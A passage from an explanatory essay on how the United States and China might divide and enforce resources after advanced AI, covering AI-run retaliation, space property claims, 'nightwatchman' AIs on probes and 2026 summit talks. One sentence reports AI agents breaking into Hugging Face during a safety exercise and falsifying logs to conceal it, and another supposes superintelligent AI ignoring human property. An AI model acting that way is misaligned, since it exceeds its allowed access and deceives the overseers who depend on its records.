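Unlike Castile or Portugal, a country with a decisive strategic advantage could manage without its partner, and sanctions or a bad reputation would do it little harm. Forethought considers several ways to make such a country keep its promise anyway.

The first is for both countries to grow at the same rate and punish small violations as they happen. Let *c* be what a country gains each year from cooperating, compared with what it would have after the other side retaliated. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be how much it values next year compared with this year. Cheating then doesn't pay as long as the one-off gain from it is less than

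*c* × *d* ÷ (1 − *d*).

If *d* is 0.9, cheating is worthwhile only if it gains more than nine years' worth of cooperation. That is a strong deterrent to building a few extra data centres, but it would not deter a move that wins outright, because the other side could not retaliate afterwards.

Forethought therefore adds two conditions, that each side can see what the other is building and that no single violation can be decisive. The nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union tried to meet both. Satellites and, later, inspectors on the ground counted missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences so that each country stayed vulnerable to the other. But the United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002, when it faced a much weaker Russia. Threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects could also keep each side vulnerable. Forethought mainly worries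 that a country might build up the decisive technology in secret, and software is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

The two countries could instead sign for a limited period. A first deal might cover only resources likely to be useful within twenty years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest later. Forethought compares this to the Antarctic Treaty's review clause, which it thinks may have made that treaty possible. But whoever is stronger at the end of the period will dictate the next terms, so a temporary deal provides much less insurance. In the example above, a country whose chance had fallen to 1% by then could expect almost nothing. Both sides might also race to improve their position before the deadline, which could wreck the first deal before it expired.

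Advanced AI might allow countries to make binding commitments. Each could give an AI system control of its retaliation and instruct it to respond to any violation, even when retaliating no longer served the country's interests. The Soviet Union built a crude version of this, known as Dead Hand, to launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. An AI system could answer a small violation with a small response. Each country could also install a system that would damage its own assets if it broke the deal. But the other side would have to be sure the system would do this, and checking might be as hard as checking for secret weapons.

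Governments would also have to trust the technology, and few generals would want to give AI systems control of retaliation given their record. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it.

The most ambitious idea is a joint enforcer, a military force that both countries build and AI systems run, with orders to uphold the treaty. A force strong enough to restrain the United States or China would be very tempting to capture, which is one reason nobody has ever built one. Forethought hopes that jointly designed AI would be harder to corrupt than human commanders. It also suggests a less drastic option, in which the two countries merge some functions until neither can easily do without the other, as members of the European Union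 did with trade policy and, in most cases, currency. They might even develop frontier AI together.

Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mixture of these methods would work, but it is unsure and concedes that the most promising ones may seem too strange to the people in charge. The 46% figure supports its case, since a deal does not have to be reliable to be worth signing. But the figure assumes that signing doesn't make a country easier to beat. If China slowed its own AI programme to comply while the United States secretly did not, China might lose a chance of winning that it would have had without the deal.

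### Everyone who did not sign

Forethought argues that a voluntary deal of this kind improves the prospects of both parties and hurts nobody else. That is correct if one of the two would otherwise have taken everything. India and Brazil would then get nothing with or without the deal, and they might do better with two great powers competing for allies. But leads in AI may stay short, as they are now. If neither the United States nor China was going to dominate, other countries would have had a share of the new resources. They would lose it under a deal that split everything between two countries with just over a fifth of the world's people.

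Other countries could legally disregard the deal, because the Outer Space Treaty bars national appropriation. At most, the United States and China could lawfully promise to stay out of each other's half, like two powers agreeing on spheres of influence. That promise would not give either country the right to turn back an Indian or Japanese spacecraft.

In practice, outsiders might have much less freedom than France and England had after 1494. Spain could not stop shipyards in Rouen or Bristol from building ships, but advanced AI needs chips that only a few companies can make.

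The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the American group published in July 2026, shows how two governments could use that bottleneck. In it, the United States and China work together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan but does not predict that anyone will follow it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the important companies and factories are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The two governments would tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could also track down 98.5% of the chips already in use.

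A deal enforced like this would bind excluded powers without their consent. It would resemble the line Britain and Germany drew across East Africa in 1886, which held largely because no other state was both able and willing to contest it. But "client states" may be too strong a term for Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies are essential to making the best chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print those chips' finest patterns. These governments have often gone along with American export controls, but they seem unlikely to take orders from Beijing as well. An outsider cut off from chips would also have a strong reason to build its own industry. That would probably take many years, so such a deal might bind outsiders for a long time, but not forever.

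Excluded companies are in a weaker position than excluded states, because each is subject to a government that could write the deal into law. The exception might be a company so far ahead that its government depended on it. Both countries would probably want that company's signature too.

### Selling the stars

A two-power deal does not settle who owns each half. *AI 2040* addresses this in an epilogue and a supplement on governing space. In the epilogue, people receive claims to resources beyond Earth and can trade them. An equal share of the reachable universe would be enormous even among some ten billion people, but many would sell theirs for property on Earth. Those who were already rich when AGI arrived could therefore own many galaxies permanently.

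Critics object most strongly to the permanence. A second mansion adds little to anyone's life, but more energy could provide extra years of life, or of thinking and experience for people who run on computers. Someone with a thousand galaxies might have about a thousand times as many years as someone with one. Free trading also has a bad precedent, which Forethought mentions in its own discussion of early deals. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost at once for very little during hyperinflation, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

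A final division would also reward haste. If people expect to keep permanently whatever they hold when AGI arrives, they have a strong reason to grab as much as they can beforehand and to oppose safety measures that might slow them down. The supplement describes a version of this problem, in which people spend the intelligence explosion competing for bargaining power.

One remedy is to ban the sale of the claims, as many countries do with pension rights. This would prevent some trades that both sides wanted, but it would stop desperate or badly informed people from losing everything.

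Another option is to divide only a little at first. The supplement discusses releasing a tenth of the resources now, another tenth in a century and another after a millennium. A critic's version would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years and leave each shell beyond that to a later process. Since the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, the first allocation would cover well under 1% of the galaxy. Either version would reduce the damage a bad early decision could do, though recipients of the first share might use it to control the next allocation.

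A more basic objection is that no such titles would survive. Property depends on somebody's power to enforce it, and a superintelligent AI, or the few people controlling one, would have no obvious reason to honour a register of who owns which galaxies. Several such AIs might find it useful to respect one another's property, as states do, but that arrangement would not include humans. Defenders of property rights reply that if AI goes well, it will probably be because developers trained it to follow the law and their published rules. The existing order might then continue because nobody had the time or the authority to replace it.

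Some defenders also point out that ownership doesn't always need a court. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied a simple model of two animals that both want a territory worth *V*, where losing a fight costs *C*. Suppose every animal fights if it already holds the territory and retreats if it is the intruder. Each is the holder half the time, so on average it gets ½*V*. An animal that always fought would win *V* without a struggle when it was the holder. As an intruder it would have to fight and, with an even chance of winning, would get (*V* − *C*)/2. Its average is

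¾*V* − ¼*C*,

which is less than ½*V* whenever *C* is greater than *V*. Respect for the holder can therefore maintain itself, with no police, if a fight costs more than the territory is worth.

The model supports the sceptics' case at least as much. A galaxy is an immense prize, and a much stronger AI would risk little by taking one from its human owners. The animals in the model also defer to whoever is already in the territory, so the custom would not protect the holder of a certificate for a place nobody has reached.

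### Policing the settlers

The supplement proposes that every probe bound for another star carry a "nightwatchman" AI to stop the new colony from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea, starting from the problem of distance. If settlers from one galaxy conquered another, their neighbours might not know for millions of years, and would then have little reason to punish them. Enforcement would therefore have to be local and preventive.

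Each nightwatchman would therefore keep a decisive advantage over the colony it travelled with. It would inspect large factories and computers and allow probes to leave only with a copy of the nightwatchman aboard. It would enforce a few rules, such as respect for property and a ban on weapons that could destroy the universe, and otherwise let the colonists govern themselves.

Forethought admits that this scheme would itself be a lock-in. If the code were too broad or too hard to change, it could block moral progress everywhere, but making it too easy to change would invite tampering. A single bug could affect every colony at once. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme unless designers could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. It wants careful reflection before anybody settles the final rules, even if this delays the first launches.

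Like the line of 1494, the scheme would not bind states outside the agreement, and one of them could launch a probe without a nightwatchman. To work, it would need the consent of every country able to reach another star, or enough force to stop those that refused. No country can yet send a settlement to another star, so governments have time to seek that consent.

They could also agree on rules that do not divide anything yet. *how to make the future better*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests temporary norms, or rules that take effect only if something happens, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the growth of the space economy to 1% of Earth's, roughly a trillion dollars a year. Countries could commit to such a rule while still uncertain who would benefit, but it would need a trigger that a leading country could not hide or dispute.

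### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have announced nothing close to a division of resources. Before receiving Xi Jinping, China's president, in Washington in September 2026, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was also China's position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the two-day summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

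The summit did produce a promise to keep talking. The official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), call the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American version and an "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. Both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another meeting in or by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The first session had already taken place during a round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

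The incident channel needs a good deal of work before it can be useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying that the countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said they were still setting up the channel.

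Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

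This is a modest result, but some of it could matter for a larger deal. Matched growth, the simplest of the enforcement methods, requires each country to know roughly what the other is building. Shared testing methods and regular accident reports would be a start, though they would reveal nothing about a secret project.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have gone nearly as far as relations now allow. He says the United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Forethought's model, this is a good time to sign an agreement, because neither side's chance of winning is close to zero. But both governments are behaving more like competitors who expect to win. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterwards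 that American companies had to keep their lead.
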